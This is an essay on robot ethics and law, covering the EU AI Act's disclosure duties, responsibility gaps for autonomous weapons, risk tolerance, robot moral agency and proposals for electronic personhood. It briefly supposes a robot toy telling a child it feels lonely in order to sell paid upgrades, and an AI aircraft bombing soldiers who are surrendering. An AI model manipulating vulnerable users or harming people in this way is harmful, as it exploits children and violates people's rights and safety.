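Lawmakers changed the starting date for only one of the duties in Article 50, the Article 50(2) duty to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, video, audio and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. That date has passed, so the duty now covers older systems too. Under a separate duty, an organisation that uses a robot to read people's emotions must tell them.

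Müller also expected this kind of deception to be rare, "given robot hardware". He was writing about robots, so chatbots, which have no hardware to give them away, do not prove him wrong. The AI Act has an exception that fits his reasoning, as providers need not tell people what is already obvious. The Slovenian regulator's guidance, AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, gives the example of a dancing robot whose mechanical parts are visible. But humanoid robots and robotic pets can still fall under the duty to inform people, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A small child or a person with dementia may not find it obvious that a furry, talking animal is a machine.

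The July 2026 changes also leave some doubt about which robots Article 50 covers. Once machinery has moved out of the main scheme, only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 is not one of them. Article 50 presumably still covers a robot's conversational software if that software has no safety function, but the wording does not make this certain.

Even where Article 50(1) applies, it requires less than the drafters wanted, because they also wanted owners to be able to find out a robot's purpose. A robot toy could announce that it is an AI, then tell a child that it feels lonely and ask for paid upgrades. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour, but only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It is unclear whether a few unwanted purchases would count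 as significant harm. A designer who reads only that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" would not learn that failing to disclose the AI can now lead to a large fine in the EU, or that a searchable database of what each toy was built to do is still only something the drafters hoped for.

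## Who is responsible for what a robot does?

Principle 2 opens by stating that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. This means that a robot cannot be responsible for what it does, but readers may also take it to mean that some human always is. The drafters hold this second view, at least about robots that break the law, but it does not follow from the first. For example, a tree is not a responsible agent either, and sometimes nobody is to blame when a falling tree kills a passer-by.

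Müller spends only a few sentences on responsibility, mostly under principle 5, where he asks the drafters to separate liability from moral responsibility. He writes that even autonomous robots do not take moral responsibility away from humans. He thinks existing law may well be sufficient to deal with liability, because other products have already gone wrong in cases where it was hard to identify a liable human. Müller also suspects that designers have moral responsibilities of their own, and would like regulation to make it clearer who is morally responsible. He ends by crediting Tony Prescott, the chair of the Sheffield workshop, with the point that nobody knows whether people will one day want to assign moral responsibility to "non-natural agents".

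Müller's claim about moral responsibility relies on an earlier paper about military robots that he wrote with the philosopher Thomas Simpson. That paper's conclusion is more complicated than his one-sentence summary.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to discuss machines that adapt to their surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for some of the killings. Simpson and Müller replied to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015).

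Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that neither the designers, nor the commander, nor the robot would be responsible. The designers built a system that learns, so they could not predict or control what it would do. The commander gave the orders, but commanders are not responsible when a subordinate disobeys. The robot cannot be punished unless it can suffer. A robot complex enough to suffer would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered too, so sending it to war instead of a person would bring no moral gain.

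Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for anyone else to be responsible for their actions, and too little to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller accept that gaps of this kind exist. Two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully morally responsible. But they think Sparrow is wrong about child soldiers. When the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and nearby countries, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings. Giving people weapons they are not competent to use is negligent, just as letting a learner drive alone is. Simpson and Müller say an army is also negligent if it deploys a robot that is nearly, but not fully, competent.

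This reply works only if deploying the robot was negligent. A commander may deploy a thoroughly tested robot that makes fewer mistakes than human soldiers, and the robot may still bomb the wrong people. For such cases Simpson and Müller need their second argument, about ordinary engineering.

### The bridge and the drug

A system's "tolerance level" is how reliable it has to be. Setting it means weighing the cost of building the system against its value, the expected cost of failure and who would suffer. A bridge, for example, might have to last 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, through earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 and under vehicles of up to five tons. The engineer is responsible for building to that standard, a public official for checking the work, and drivers for obeying the posted limits.

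Suppose the bridge collapses and kills someone. If a driver took a seven-ton truck across, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was laxer than morality requires, and was not at fault for not knowing this, the responsibility is public. But if the bridge fell after rainfall expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

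Their second example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose the standard allows this side effect in at most one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets the standard, since that depends on how many other patients have them. The company knows its product will harm a few people, so it is responsible for the harm and may owe them compensation. But it is not blameworthy if the drug meets the standard and is valuable overall.

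Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for military robots in the same way. Public authorities have to regulate the robots, engineers have to build them to the tolerance level, and commanders have to use them within the set limits. Anyone who fails to do their part is blameworthy for the deaths that result. But if the tolerance level allows any failures, as with a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, there may be deaths for which nobody is blameworthy. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap" and accept it.

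Müller's claim that robots do not take moral responsibility away from humans is therefore true only in a limited sense. Humans keep their duties to regulate, build and deploy robots carefully, and may owe compensation when a robot fails. But Simpson and Müller, who reject the gap in blame that Sparrow described, accept a narrower one. Their view also conflicts with the drafters' claim that moral responsibility for a robot's lawbreaking always lies with a human.

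### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller judge whether this gap is acceptable by whether the robots distribute risk fairly. An army that sends robots protects its own soldiers but exposes civilians on the other side to a new risk they never agreed to. To test whether this is unfair, they compare policies for protecting 20 million people. They take the first two, E and F, from the philosopher James Lenman.

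| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been with no action. G makes everyone safer than before, though not equally. H would be fairer than G, with the same number of deaths.

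Simpson and Müller argue that military robots can resemble G. Soldiers on the side with the robots face no risk, and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from human soldiers. Nothing like H is available, because the technology cannot protect those civilians as well as it protects the soldiers it replaces. Simpson and Müller therefore require the risk to civilians to be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as is technologically feasible. They admit that experts disagree about whether robots will meet the first condition, and that robots might be wrong for other reasons, such as making it too easy to go to war. They advise governments to regulate such weapons rather than ban them.

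The same test can apply to civilian robots. A pedestrian may gain nothing from a delivery robot and may never have agreed to have it on the pavement. If the robot replaces a van that was more dangerous to pedestrians, the pedestrian is still better off. If it only adds to the traffic, the first condition fails.

### Is a robot enough like a bridge?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable. They mainly object that Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to prove. Engineers know how to set reasonable standards for bridges, but whether anyone can do so for AI is the question in dispute, because AI can behave unpredictably and its manufacturers, programmers and users all influence it.

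They also fear that "as low as is technologically feasible" will sound like a matter for engineers, who may sincerely consider themselves blameless when the public would not. They argue that blame is only one part of responsibility. People also owe each other explanations for their actions, public bodies owe explanations to citizens, and engineers have a duty to prevent harm. AI can create gaps in each of these forms of responsibility.

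The worry about engineers seems overstated, because Simpson and Müller treat the tolerance level as partly a moral judgement and say public authorities should set it. The mefloquine example also partly answers the main objection, since a regulator can measure how often a robot fails without predicting each failure. But unlike a drug, a robot that keeps learning after approval may change until its test results no longer apply. Regulators could forbid further learning or require new tests, but Simpson and Müller do not discuss either option.

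A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Robots, Bridges, and Responsibiliy*, defends their theory of blame and concludes that the additional gaps do not show it to be false. This seems right, because a theory of blame does not have to cover every duty to explain. But the drafters of principle 2 wrote about responsibility in general, so they would also need an answer to the other gaps.

Other recent writers deny the gap more directly. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), Sparrow's commander can still be blamed because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" and assigns separate responsibilities to designers, deployers and operators. But choosing to activate a machine does not seem enough for blame. A commander who had good reason to trust a well-tested weapon could not have foreseen that it would bomb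 surrendering soldiers.

### Why robots are not responsible agents

All of this assumes that the robot itself cannot be to blame. Sharkey agrees but points out that principle 2 gives no reasons for this, and offers a biological reason and a social reason.

The biological reason draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to hormones such as oxytocin leading mammals to extend their care for themselves to their offspring and kin. Humans and other mammals also feel pain when others exclude or disapprove of them. A robot does not care even about its own body, and would feel nothing if someone removed one of its wheels. The social reason is that a robot always depends on human decisions, including the decision to let it act unpredictably. Sharkey borrows an example from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, in which a person who holds a door open for someone carrying a package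 deserves some credit but an automatic door does not.

The biological argument explains how mammals became moral, but does not prove that this is the only way to become moral. Sharkey concedes that a future robot might learn morality, but is sceptical, partly because there were no convincing examples in 2017. The social argument is a better reason for holding humans responsible, though it does not settle which humans are responsible or whether they deserve blame for outcomes they could not foresee.

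Sharkey also concludes, as the drafters did not, that if robots lack moral understanding, people should keep them out of roles that require moral decisions. These include decisions about whether to kill someone, when to punish or restrain a child, and when to share an older person's private information. Sharkey and Müller disagree here. Sharkey cites the UN expert Christof Heyns, who held that people have a right to have life-and-death decisions about them made by other people. A robot that made such decisions would violate this right even if it had a better safety record. In reply to a similar objection, Simpson and Müller argue that standards of respect depend partly on convention, and they expect the horror of death by robot to fade as robots become familiar. But people can get used to disrespectful treatment, so the loss of horror would not show that killing by robot is respectful.

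### Tools, companions and property

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, questions the factual claims behind the Principles. He observes that the drafters move from the modest statement that robots are "multi-use tools" to the much stronger one that they are "just tools", which rules out their also being companions. Prescott, who is a director of a company that develops companion robots, separates what robots are from how people see them:

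| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as more than tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | The position of the Principles. The issues are the responsibility of makers and users, and deceptive design. | People may value their relationships with robots, or believe that robots suffer when they do not. |
| **Robots have significant psychological capacities** | People may create machines that can suffer and treat them as tools without noticing. | People have to live alongside a new kind of entity. |

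Prescott accepts that most current robots are little more than tools. But he doubts that transparency will make people see them that way, since viewers of a 1944 animation of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as if they were people. In the longer term, he expects robots that are neither alive like animals nor merely mechanical.

Prescott's table does not show that robots could be responsible agents. A robot able to suffer might deserve protection, as an animal does, without deserving blame. He himself notes that a psychological capacity need not have any particular moral consequence.

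Bryson argues that people should not build robots that are persons, because people make and own robots, and owning a person is wrong. Bryson grants that building a robot that suffers might be feasible, but considers it as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. This is an argument about what to build, so Prescott's claim that such robots are possible does not refute it. But Bryson's argument would not help if someone built one anyway or, as Prescott fears, without realising it.

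### Responsibility on a hospital ward

Even if only humans can be responsible, introducing a robot can change which humans are responsible. Boddington considers a robot that takes over some of a healthcare assistant's work on a hospital ward. The assistant's responsibilities then pass to other people or get overlooked. Staff may come to see a mundane task as technical, or a skilled task as routine. A lack of care that would once have been culpable may look like trouble operating a machine.

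For example, an assistant who helps patients eat may also notice when one seems confused and tell a nurse. If a robot takes over the meals and nobody is assigned to watch for confusion, a patient may deteriorate even though everyone has carried out their formal duties. Boddington adds that hospital managers may not know this work exists, because junior staff often do it. The remedy is for robotics professionals to study the ward with its staff and agree where the designers' responsibility ends and the users' begins.

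Boddington's example suggests that Müller's division between liability and moral responsibility is too coarse for a hospital. Staff also need to know who has which task before anything goes wrong.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017, two months before Müller's comment appeared online, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a different answer, in which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was one of several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

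An electronic person need not be a moral agent, just as a company can owe compensation although it has no feelings. Bryson's argument about ownership does not settle whether robots can be legal persons, since companies are legal persons even though shareholders own them. In 2017, Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued separately against legal personhood for robots, warning that people could use such robots to shield themselves from liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a legal status for robots could draw attention away from human blame and from the duty to prevent harm.

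The European Commission never proposed the idea. More than 150 experts opposed it in an open letter in 2018, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it has since withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub reports.

Whether AI systems should have legal personality is still an open question elsewhere. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper that raised the option for some AI systems without recommending it. Some American states have moved to rule it out. Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood.

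The hardest cases for existing law may be systems with no identifiable human behind them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI agent that keeps operating after its owner dies, and another whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. Müller remarks that the law already copes with products whose liable party is hard to identify, but this does not quite cover these cases, because there may be nobody left to sue. Still, legal personality would help victims only if the system had money or insurance, and lawmakers could require insurance without making the system a person.

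### Müller's view in 2026

Müller returned to these questions in early 2026, when he revised his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He still writes that most countries have sophisticated civil and criminal law for settling liability. He treats legal personality as wholly separate from moral status, and says that legal entities such as companies can be financially but not criminally liable. The claim about criminal liability is not true everywhere, since British courts can convict a company of corporate manslaughter.

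In the encyclopedia entry, Müller is more cautious about moral responsibility than he was in 2017. He suggests that there may not be someone responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how risk is distributed, as he and Simpson had argued. But he leaves open whether AI challenges the way people assign responsibility or only causes "temporary confusion". He may not have changed his mind, since an encyclopedia entry has to survey a debate.

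The entry also gives reasons that the drafters left out of principle 2. On the traditional view that Müller describes, a moral agent needs knowledge of the world, control over its actions, the ability to act on reasons it has reflected on, and the capacity for joy or suffering. He is tempted to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, because it cannot reflect on its values or change them. If these are the right conditions, Prescott's question is not only about what people will want, because a robot that met none of the conditions would not deserve blame even if people decided to blame it.
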